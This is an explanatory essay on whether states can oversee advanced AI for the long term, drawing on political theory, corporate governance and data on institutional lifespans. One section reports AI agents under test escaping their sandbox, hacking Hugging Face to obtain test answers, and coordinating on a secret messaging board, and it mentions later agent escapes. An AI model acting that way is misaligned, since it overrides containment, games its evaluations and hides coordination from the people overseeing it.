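# Can the state guard long-term human interests over advanced AI, and can constitutional and legislative reform make it fit to?

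## What would it take for the state to guard people against advanced AI?

Advanced AI means the most capable AI systems of the day and the stronger ones that developers expect to build later. A few private companies make these systems. Political theorists, lawyers and legislators disagree about who should oversee their work on behalf of everyone else, including future generations. The state is the obvious candidate because it makes law, commands police and armies, and usually outlives the people who run it. It is an open question whether the state would do this job well, and whether new constitutional rules and statutes could make it do the job better.

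### States, governments and time

In everyday speech, "the government" can mean either the state or the government of the day. The state is the lasting legal and coercive organisation of a country, made up of its courts, ministries, tax offices and armed forces, and the law that holds them together. The government of the day is the people who hold office in the state at a given time. When a government loses an election, the state keeps its treaties, its debts and most of its staff, but it may well drop that government's policies. For example, one of Donald Trump's first acts on returning to the American presidency in January 2025 was to roll back his predecessor's executive order on AI, as *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, recounts. The order had been in place for less than fifteen months.

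An institution's lifespan similarly differs from its planning horizon, which is how far ahead it considers consequences when making decisions. The US Environmental Protection Agency dates only from 1970, yet its radiation standard for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which has never opened, covers a million years. A ministry that is two centuries old can spend most of its effort on this year's budget. The great age of some states is therefore weaker evidence of long-term planning than it seems, because a long life allows an institution to look far ahead but something else has to make it do so.

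### AGI and the companies that build towards it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, from writing software and running experiments to drafting contracts. People have no agreed test for "nearly all", so they can disagree about whether a given system qualifies. For a state trying to protect people, the label matters less than what the systems that precede AGI can already do. Owners can copy a capable system to create as many workers as there are computers to run it. Developers also increasingly build agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out long chains of actions without a person approving each step.

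AI capabilities rose fast in 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three American frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI systems), all released within ten days in November. Anthropic reports that its model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists in many fields. The best models scored below 10% when the exam came out in early 2025. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because Anthropic let it use tools and scored the results itself. A more concrete sign of progress is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

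States build almost no advanced AI themselves. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that this kind of machine learning began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index was tracking. The essay likens the companies to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. The comparison is a stretch, and the essay acknowledges that today's companies lack that degree of economic or military power. Its more useful observation is that most states outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new laws regulating AI, for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere.

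### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them. They got out, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and remained active inside its systems for about two and a half days.

Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agent took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agent moved from OpenAI's sandbox to an outside machine, then exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing software, which exposed passwords and other credentials and let it run its own code on a working server. The investigators believe the agent inferred that Hugging Face might hold the reference solutions to its test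 and went after those instead of solving the problem it had been set. They say the only customer content it reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to such tests.

No person told the agents to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges in its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models were running with reduced safeguards, so that testers could see their full ability, and that they also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. There were hundreds of agents, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. They coordinated the attack on a secret messaging board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

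On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. (California is a US state, and so part of the American state in the wider sense.) Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, when it had told the public of 27 incidents. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has yet tested it. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they should not have, which gives his reply some support. California wants $2,500 from each defendant per violation, which would come to $200,000 apiece if the court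 counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, though it may count differently. That sum looks small, and the injunction that California also seeks could matter a good deal more.

### What oversight consists of

To oversee AGI, or the systems that come before it, an institution would have to know what developers are building, be able to forbid or stop it, decide who may use it, and answer to the public for all of this. The events of 2026 give some idea of how much each of these tasks would require.

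The state would first need to know more about what happens at AI companies. Bonta's figure of 80 came from an official investigation, yet he still accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. Outside experts who work by invitation see less. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the breach, but only for the week from 7 to 13 July. They wrote an impressive 91 pages about that week, but only the company's own account covers the rest of the year. Law can help the state learn a little more. Tam notes in *United States*, a survey of American requirements, that since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical incidents.

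Knowledge also takes staff and money. The centre that assesses new models for the American government has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together released 44 models in 2026 by mid-November, according to the Hindi daily Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). That is nearly one a week, not counting the models that the companies use only internally, which is where the July breach began.

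Stopping a system requires legal authority and a working off switch. Britain lacks the legal authority. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment, any legal right to examine models, or any duty to report incidents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Washington that would let a new regulator block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December.

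Shutting a system down is a separate problem. Bonta alleges that on 20 September another OpenAI agent left its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but IBTimes UK reports that the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. If the company's own staff needed two hours, a ministry would have needed longer, even with a good statute, unless it had staff on site or had already required an automatic cut-off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, anyone with the hardware can run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies or shut them all down. Any prohibition on such a model has to come before its release.

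The US government has already begun deciding who may use advanced AI systems, without much law behind it. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials examine frontier models before release. Later that month OpenAI restricted a new model at the administration's request, and Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was now dictating which companies got access, but a White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports both accounts. Hashim and colleagues side with the first, describing one of the bills, which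 would require a licence for each release, as in effect formalising what the administration already does.

It is sensible to restrict a model that finds security flaws in browsers to people who will fix them. But the same power would let an administration favour its friends, and outsiders cannot tell which it is doing unless it publishes its criteria. The administration's record on disclosure is poor. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised its framework for testing models in August but had not released it. The federal testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this reporting will suppress unwelcome findings, while others hope that closeness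 to the president will bring the centre more money.

The companies' own promises are not enough to guard people against advanced AI. On 29 September, six of them signed a one-page White House accord that is entirely voluntary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a review by a committee of each company's board by the end of January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors may find a great deal, but under this arrangement their client is the company, and the public has no standing to ask for the findings.

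### Four conditions for a guardian

A guardian is an institution that holds power over something on behalf of others and has a duty to use that power in their interest. The idea comes from private law, where a trustee may manage a child's inheritance until the child grows up. For this to go well, the trustee has to stay in place until then and needs some motive, such as affection, a fee or fear of disgrace, to look after the money instead of spending it. The bank has to obey the trustee's instructions, and the trustee has to know enough to give sensible ones. Somebody, usually a court, must also be able to demand the accounts and remove a trustee who has cheated.

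A guardian must endure, have a motive to serve the people it guards, be able to act, and be answerable. A body can easily meet some of these conditions and fail the rest. METR and Redwood could describe what OpenAI's agents had done, but neither could order OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI can halt its own training runs faster than any ministry could, but it sells the results, and Bonta blames the breach on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The American testing centre belongs to a state that may well outlast every AI company now trading, but that longevity does little to help a centre with $10 million and an acting director. States also differ in their ability to act. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

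The conditions also conflict with one another. Regular elections keep a government answerable to current voters, but they also tempt it to neglect people who will live later. Strong powers over developers help a state protect people as long as its motives are sound, but make it more dangerous if they stop being so. A government is least answerable to people not yet born, who cannot vote, sue or give evidence, so someone alive has to hold it to account on their behalf.

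The political theorist David Runciman has argued for relying on the state because states last and have the power to compel. The main counterargument is that a state pursues its own survival, and may have less reason to serve its people if AI takes over the work and fighting it once needed them for. Advocates of reform accept that danger. They hope to make the state answerable through constitutional rules and statutes strong enough to give it a reason to serve its people even when it could manage without them.

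## Why might only the state look far enough ahead?

The argument for relying on the state joins a seventeenth-century account of what a state is to later claims about what makes rulers patient and what they owe their people. No single writer defends all of it. Its premises are these:

1. The state outlives the people who run it and live under it.
2. The state has powers that companies lack. It commands an army, issues a currency and collects taxes, so it can compel AI developers and absorb losses for decades.
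3. Rulers who expect to stay in power gain by protecting the people they tax.
4. The state owes its people a duty to use its powers for their benefit.
5. No company can match the state on all of these points.

Anyone who accepts all five has good reason to look to the state alone for long-term protection from advanced AI, but some are much easier to accept than others.

### Hobbes's artificial man

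The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) in the aftermath of civil war, and he wanted a form of rule that would keep the peace whoever was in charge. In the introduction, he describes the state as an artificial man, larger and stronger than natural men and built to protect them. He says it moves by its own springs and wheels, like a watch.

Hobbes also has a more exact idea, the artificial person, whose words and actions count as representing somebody else's. A lawyer who signs a contract for a client is an artificial person. A sovereign who signs a treaty binds the whole country in the same way, including people who have never heard of the treaty.

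Kings die, as lawyers do, so Hobbes argues in the part of *Leviathan* called *Of Common-Wealth* that a state needs an "Artificiall Eternity", meaning a rule of succession. Without one, people under a king would fall back into war as soon as he died. If an elected king has no right to name his successor, and nobody else has a known right to choose one, Hobbes says the state dies with him. But a child can inherit the throne, because regents govern in the child's name. A state therefore outlasts the people who run it only if it has a rule for replacing them and people follow that rule.

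Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, extends this picture to companies. States and companies are both artificial agents, made by people and able to decide and act in their own name, and AI is the newest kind. Futurists use "the Singularity" for a moment when machines change what it is to be human, and Runciman thinks something like it has already happened, which he calls the First Singularity. Modern states, and later modern companies, spread across the world because people could copy the design from one country to another. Over the past two centuries, economic growth took off after millennia of near standstill, and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman lists rival explanations (science, industry, capitalism, luck) and claims only that states and companies "facilitated" the change, which is probably true but falls well short of showing that they caused it.

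Runciman expects unaided human beings to have little influence over a second Singularity, if one comes. In his view, they will have to choose among artificial agents by asking "which of them gives us the best chance of still being us". His introduction leaves the answer open. He also asks what would happen if the power of the state joined with the power of the computer in ways that nobody could control.

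Reviewers interpret Runciman differently. Smith, in *Cyborgs Old & New*, reads him as saying that states and companies together will be the best means of restraining AI, although both now use it in ways that undermine freedom. Kirkus Reviews reads him as giving governments more weight than companies, because AI systems could hardly achieve mastery of the world without guidance from one or the other, and companies are likely to "evolve or disappear". Neither reviewer takes him to claim that only the state will do.

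The Irish minister Paschal Donohoe doubts that the state is an agent at all. In *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman’s The Handover*, he argues that states and companies have no life of their own because they do not exist independently of voters or shareholders. A state does need living people, but Hobbes's point still holds because it does not need any particular ones. For example, a state still has to repay its debts after everyone who voted for the borrowing has died.

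A bigger difficulty is that nothing in Hobbes's account gives the state foresight. Runciman stresses that Hobbes never says the state has its own intelligence, and that it has to work even with a fool in charge. Its advantage is the scale on which it can act. Donohoe mentions social insurance, which can affect people's health for a century, but this does not show that anyone looked that far ahead. States are also not the only institutions that last a long time. Runciman concedes that every state must end eventually, and that the Catholic Church has lasted two thousand years.

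### An army, a currency and taxpayers

Runciman distinguishes states from companies more sharply in a November 2023 conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*). He says that even the most powerful companies still lack an army and a currency, and that when Facebook planned its own currency, Libra, the US Treasury "killed it like that". Libra never launched, but the project continued under another name until 2022, and several regulators helped end it.

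Lewis offers the East India Company, which ran its own military, as a counterexample. But the company's fate tends to support Runciman, because the British state took over its territories and army after the Indian rebellion of 1857. Armies matter to AI policy because they are the state's last resort for enforcing a court order, such as one to close a data centre.

A state can survive its own mistakes because taxpayers bail it out. Runciman says that the American state wasted more money during the Second World War than any organisation in history, on ships that sank and aircraft that crashed, and that the same kind of spending later produced the internet. He adds that states spend this way when their existence seems to be at stake, so his examples are weak evidence of what they would do in peacetime.

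Some companies now raise money on the scale of states. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale in November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), more than many governments spend in a year. But its investors hope to get more back than they put in, and it has suppliers to pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the sale. A company in that position has to keep selling, whereas a state can write off a failed programme and leave taxpayers with the bill. Taxpayers cannot sell their stake in the programme, though they can vote out the government that spent the money.

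### Why a bandit might protect his victims

An army gives a ruler the means to protect people but no reason to do so. Hobbes argued in passing that rulers do have a reason, because no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor or too weak to fight. He meant this as a point in favour of monarchy, but he also admitted that rulers mostly put their private interest first when it conflicts with the public one.

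The American economist Mancur Olson turned this idea into a theory. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) starts with Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress other bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to roving bandits, even though he robbed them continuously and roving bandits soon moved on.

Olson explains the preference by what each sort of bandit stands to gain. A roving bandit takes everything, because another bandit will take whatever he leaves. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A "stationary bandit" settles down, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share as tax. His victims then have a reason to plant and save, and his takings grow with their harvests. He will also pay for public goods, such as order, when they raise output enough. If he takes a third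 of income, an extra dollar spent on order pays for itself once it raises national income by three dollars, because he gets one of the three. In general, a ruler whose share is *s* stops spending when his last dollar adds only 1/*s* dollars to national income. He therefore leaves undone many projects that would benefit the country but add less than that per dollar.

A democratic majority has better incentives than an autocrat because its members also earn a living. At the autocrat's chosen tax rate of one third, the last dollar he collects shrinks national income by three dollars. He loses a third of that, which cancels the dollar he gained. A majority that earned another third of national income in the market would lose two dollars for the last one it collected, so it would set a lower tax rate. Small interest groups have the worst incentives. A lobby whose members earn one per cent of national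 income has reason to press for favours until the damage to society is a hundred times what it wins. A frontier developer that lobbies against a safety rule has incentives much closer to the lobby's than to the majority's.

All of this depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. Take a farm worth 100 that pays 5 a year in tax. A ruler who counts on thirty more years collects 150 by leaving it alone, ignoring interest. One who expects to fall within the year does better to seize it, which makes him a roving bandit again. He cannot credibly promise not to, because an autocrat by definition has no court above him to enforce the promise. Olson thinks this is why subjects had good reason to mean it when they shouted "long live the king", and why they often accepted hereditary succession even though the king's son was almost never the best person for the job.

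Electing leaders is not enough to make a state look far ahead, since Olson grants that their horizons may be even shorter than a typical autocrat's. He attributes the long view in a secure democracy to its courts and legal rights, which stay in place when leaders change. People there set up trusts for their great-grandchildren because they expect the law to uphold those trusts. If Olson is right, a state looks far ahead because its law binds the government of the day.

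Olson illustrates his model with historical examples but does not test it statistically. In the model, rulers have reason to care about future people only as future taxpayers. He likens the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and a ruler who found a way to do without taxpayers would lose that reason to protect them.

### The state as fiduciary

Evan Fox-Decent, a Canadian legal theorist, bases the state's duty to its people on the power it holds over them rather than on the ruler's self-interest. In *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011) he argues that the state is a fiduciary, the legal term for a guardian such as the trustee of a child's inheritance. The state taxes, judges and punishes people, which no private person may do, and they are exposed if it does these things badly. Fox-Decent concludes that the state may hold such power only on condition that it serves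 them, whether or not they ever agreed to it. Because a state has millions of beneficiaries whose interests conflict, it cannot be wholly loyal to each of them, as a trustee can be to one child, so its duty is to treat them fairly and reasonably.

Fox-Decent's theory gives citizens a ground for complaint and courts a standard to apply. It may even cover people not yet born, since they can already be beneficiaries of private trusts. But the theory is about what states owe, and a state can owe a duty for centuries without performing it.

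In *David Runciman's armchair politics*, a review of *The Handover* for the *New Statesman*, Eagleton (2023) argues that the historical record is much worse than that. He says the state was never as independent as Runciman suggests, and that it served "a specific class" by forcing open markets for investors and coercing people into cheap labour. Runciman writes that "we" handed control to states in return for safer and healthier lives. Eagleton asks whether that "we" includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism, or the Native Americans whom European settlers massacred. He thinks Runciman is presenting his ideal of a state that stands above society as historical fact.

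Much of this is hard to dispute. The best reply drops the claim that the state is neutral and relies instead on Olson, who assumes that rulers are selfish and that most governments began in conquest. Selfish rulers still kept order. Olson also describes how rule by a few can widen. After England's civil wars, no faction was strong enough to crush the rest, so in 1689 they settled for a Parliament that included them all, with independent courts and a Bill of Rights to protect themselves from one another. Groups outside the settlement later won the vote, partly because those inside profited from dealing with them and would have suffered heavy losses in suppressing them.

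That reply works for people who have something to withhold. English workers could strike, and employers needed them. Indian peasants had much less leverage over a government in London, and people not yet born have none over anyone. Eagleton's objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that a state will look after everyone in its power. It does not strengthen the case for companies, since a company conquered much of India.

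### Companies as rival guardians

A company can write a duty to the public into its own charter, and Anthropic has done so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) points out that ordinary company law gives directors little reason to count the harm a product does to people who never deal with the company, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

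Because the company thought this legal form too weak alone, it also created a trust with five seats for trustees who have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board. The trustees have used this power, for example to appoint Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but a board they had chosen could.

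Anthropic has planned for succession as well. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so public investors remain in the minority however many shares they buy. When most of the founders have gone, this extra voting power will lapse and the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once favoured divided boards because they stop a hostile buyer from replacing all the directors at once. Such a board also gives a company a fairly good version of Hobbes's artificial eternity, because it continues as its members change.

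The trust is weaker than it looks. Anthropic calls it an experiment, and under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz takes the 2026 filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so the public has no say in the choice, even though the trust exists for its benefit.

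OpenAI tried a similar design earlier, and it failed its first serious test. In November 2023 the company's board, which answered to a non-profit and had no duty to maximise profit, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Speaking with Lewis only days later, Runciman took the sacking as proof that a company's internal structure matters as much as the algorithms it builds. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, he returned within the week, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

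When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business and took a stake of about a quarter in it. Before the reorganisation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated terms that let a safety committee of the foundation halt the release of a model. The power to halt a release, which is the foundation's strongest, therefore depends partly on an agreement with two American states.

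Neither company kept closely to its promises in 2026. Anthropic's published scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The company rewrote the policy in February, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Both companies paused that summer anyway. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI suspended a late stage of training for its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations during tests, announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after the agent escaped on the 20th, OpenAI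 announced a much wider pause, covering all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved a release planned for October, according to Reuters.

These pauses count against the claim that only the state can look far enough ahead. Two companies slowed down in a fierce race although no statute required them to. But both acted only after their systems had gained access they should not have had, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

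Neither has promised to slow down alone in future. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate how fast they advance the frontier. Mowshowitz reads the company's share filing as a commitment to let outside evaluators in, with everything else conditional on the whole industry doing the same. That is reasonable for a company whose rivals would take any lead it gave up. A state, unlike a company, can order every developer in its territory to stop at once, so that none loses ground to domestic competitors by obeying. This power is a better reason for turning to the state than the state's age, and it would apply even to a young state with poor foresight. But it ends at the state's borders, so a state that stopped its own developers could lose ground to rival states.

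## Do states last longer and plan further ahead than other institutions?

The state is appealing as a guardian largely because it lasts. It should still exist in fifty or a hundred years, when some effects of advanced AI may only be starting and many of today's developers may be gone. Researchers have measured how long states, companies and constitutions last, mostly with survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to estimate how the risk of death changes with age. They found that states last much longer than companies. The evidence that the people running states plan fifty or a hundred years ahead is much weaker.

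### How long states last

Marten Scheffer, an ecologist at Wageningen University, and his colleagues studied 324 states that existed between about 2000 BC and AD 1800. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for its first two centuries and then levelled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so a few states lasted far longer than the rest. The researchers found a similar pattern in Europe, China and the early Americas. A person's yearly risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, which is why so few people pass 100.

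Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that Scheffer's team got much the same result from a second database of 291 societies. An earlier study of 42 empires found that an empire's risk of falling did not change with age. Scheffer's samples are far larger, so his team's findings deserve more weight. States did not become less likely to fall as they aged in either study, and in Scheffer's the younger states were less likely to fall than older ones.

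One possible reason is that older states recover more slowly from shocks. The Pueblo societies, maize farmers in what is now the south-western United States, went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the one before. This evidence is suggestive at best, and Scheffer conceded in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that most premodern states left no data that could settle the matter.

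The figure of 200 years also depends on what counts as an end. Scheffer's dates come from a database that Kemp (2024) describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. There, a state's end can be the collapse of a whole society, but also a warlord's founding of a new Chinese dynasty or Rome's change from republic to empire. The Roman army and much of Roman law continued after the Republic fell. If a state continues when its rulers change, some of these states lasted much longer than the database records. Kemp also left out thirty cases whose dates or status were too uncertain, including the Papal States and the Venetian Empire, which both lasted for centuries.

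*Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) maps more than 1,600 states and similar bodies since 3400 BC but, with rare exceptions, includes only those that lasted at least fifty years. An average lifespan calculated from it would leave out most of the states that failed young, making states look more durable than they were.

Scheffer excluded modern states, partly because they still exist and partly because he thinks they work differently. He told Resource that technology and international economic ties may make them steadier, and that it is unclear whether they follow the 200-year pattern. The United States turned 250 in July 2026. The premodern figures give no reason to think that it will fall soon or that its age will protect it.

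### Companies, constitutions and universities

Publicly traded companies disappear much faster. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed 26,561 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009, measuring each company's life from when it first reported sales to when it stopped. Its estimates of the half-life, the time it takes for half of a group to disappear, range from 7 to 12 years. The lowest estimate covers only companies that began and ended within the period, which leaves out the most durable ones. A standard method that accounts for companies that outlasted the period gives about 10.5 years. The risk of disappearing was roughly the same at every age, so a company that had lasted thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the next decade as a new one.

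Bankruptcy and liquidation account for only 8% of these companies' deaths. Another 45% were mergers and acquisitions, after which the staff and products often carry on under another name. But when a company has promised to protect the public, a takeover can matter as much as a bankruptcy, because a buyer may want Anthropic's models, for example, but not its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The average is also a poor guide to unusual companies. Daepp and colleagues use a rounder, higher risk of 10% a year for illustration. If that risk were constant, about 4,500 of 100 million companies would survive for 100 years and none for 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are centuries old, and Kongo Gumi, a Japanese firm with a founding date of AD 578, went into liquidation only in 2006. Companies that were larger at the start also tended to last longer. Anthropic is hardly typical after such a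 large share sale, and a half-life of ten years is probably too pessimistic for it.

National constitutions come somewhere in between. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. By the end of that period, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the typical lifespan at nineteen years. Thomas Jefferson thought that the dead should not govern the living, and he calculated from life expectancy tables that a constitution should also expire after nineteen years (Elkins et al., *Introduction*, 2009).

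The lifespans of constitutions differ widely between regions. University of Illinois' *Well constituted constitutions* (2007) gives about 10 years for a typical African constitution and an average of 12.4 for Latin America. In a passage quoted by I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the book also estimates that a constitution's yearly risk of ending peaks at about 27 in 1,000 at age fifteen, then falls to 20 in 1,000 by age fifty. Risks this low are hard to reconcile with a typical lifespan of nineteen years, because nearly 60% of constitutions would still be alive at that age if the yearly risk never rose above 27 in 1,000. The rise and later fall in risk is easier to believe, and it is encouraging for anyone who wants to write a new constitution. A constitution that survives its second decade seems to become safer as it ages, whereas premodern states did not.

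A country usually survives the loss of its constitution. France has had fifteen since 1791, and the Dominican Republic has written 29 since 1844. This is a problem for Olson's claim that secure democracies take a long view because of their courts and legal rights. If a constitution typically lasts two decades, the legal protections that are supposed to encourage long-term planning are much more fragile than the state itself. Ordinary law can last longer. The French civil code, though heavily amended, has been in force since 1804 and has outlasted most of those constitutions.

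The institutions with the best record of survival command no armies. The Catholic Church is older than any state now in existence, and Oxford was teaching students six centuries before the union of 1707 created Great Britain. Clark Kerr, an American university president, once counted 75 Western institutions that had begun before 1520 and survived intact, according to Higher Education Strategy Associates' *Uniquely Universal*. Sixty of them were universities. (Kerr gave somewhat different totals on other occasions.)

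Counting only the universities that survived makes them look safer than they were. *University foundations in Europe, 1400-1800*, from the University of Oxford, notes that of the fifty or so that Europeans had founded by 1400, only 32 were still active that year. Eighteen of Germany's thirty-five universities disappeared in the revolutionary decades after 1789, when states redrew the borders around them. A university can preserve knowledge for nine hundred years, but it cannot order a developer to switch off a model, and it may be unable to protect itself from the government.

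### How lifespan affects planning

Simple arithmetic shows how much difference a long life could make. Suppose an institution cares fully about everything that happens while it exists and ignores everything afterwards. If *h* is its chance of ending in any one year, its chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. That is also the weight it gives to an outcome *T* years away, compared with the same outcome today.

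| Who decides | Yearly chance of ending | Weight on an outcome 10 years away | Weight on an outcome 50 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company (half-life 10.5 years) | 6.4% | 52% | 4% |
| Constitution (half-life 19 years) | 3.6% | 69% | 16% |
| State (assumed half-life 200 years) | 0.35% | 97% | 84% |
| Officeholder (assumed) | 25% | 6% | below 0.0001% |

The table assumes a constant yearly risk, which is roughly right for companies but wrong for premodern states. The 200-year half-life for states is also generous. If 200 years is instead the average lifespan, the half-life falls to about 139 years and the state's weight on an outcome fifty years away drops from 84% to 78%, which is still about twenty times the company's.

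The officeholder in the last row makes the state's decisions, and a 25% yearly chance of leaving means an average stay of four years. A minister with that tenure has far less reason than the typical listed company to care about what happens in ten years, even though the ministry may well last for centuries. The state's 84% is therefore the most weight that survival alone could justify, and it applies only if somebody inside the state has a reason to plan for the state's whole lifetime rather than their own time in office.

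People are not as selfish as this arithmetic assumes. Ministers may care about their reputations, their parties and their grandchildren. Civil servants and judges often stay much longer than ministers, and an American federal judge can serve for life. Shareholders also have a reason to look beyond a merger, because the price a buyer pays depends partly on the profits it expects later. But that price leaves out harm to people who have no claim on the company, and much of the harm feared from advanced AI would fall on such people.

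### What voters reward

American evidence on natural disasters suggests that voters do not reward preparation for the distant future. If they did, elections could lead officeholders to plan further ahead. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared government spending on disasters with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending that would have reduced the damage. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

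The weighting formula shows why such a good investment can lose out. Suppose all $15 arrives ten years later. An officeholder with a 25% yearly chance of leaving would value it at 84 cents today, and so would not spend the dollar. The typical listed company, using its own weight, would value it at nearly $8. In practice the officeholder has even less reason to spend, because the voters Healy and Malhotra studied would give no credit for the spending even if the same party were still in power when the flood came.

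Federal budgets largely fit this reasoning. Only 3% of American federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010 went on preparedness, according to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021). Some of the gap between preparedness and relief is unavoidable, because a government can hardly refuse to help disaster victims, but a return of fifteen to one on preparedness suggests that the government was spending far too little on it.

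AI safety has the same political weakness. If officials stop a dangerous model before its release, voters see no disaster and may conclude that the officials wasted money. This may be why the American testing centre is so short of money, though a small budget could have other causes.

Voters may be less impatient than these results suggest. The WashU research attributes opposition to preparedness to missing or mistaken information about its benefits, not to a lack of experience with disasters. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, used survey experiments to vary when a policy's benefits would arrive. People valued later benefits less, but mainly because they doubted that the government would deliver them. That doubt is reasonable when the next government can break the promise. If a state kept its long-term promises, its voters might be more willing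 to pay for new ones.

Politicians also spend to win elections, though perhaps less successfully than they hope. In *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies* (2005), Adi Brender and Allan Drazen studied 68 democracies and found that deficits tended to grow in election years. New democracies accounted for the effect, which disappeared among established ones. They suggest that voters with more experience of elections and better information about the budget are harder to fool. This is consistent with the evidence on preparedness, because voters can learn to spot a giveaway in the year it happens but find it much harder to notice that a flood defence was never built.

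### Whether autocracies do better

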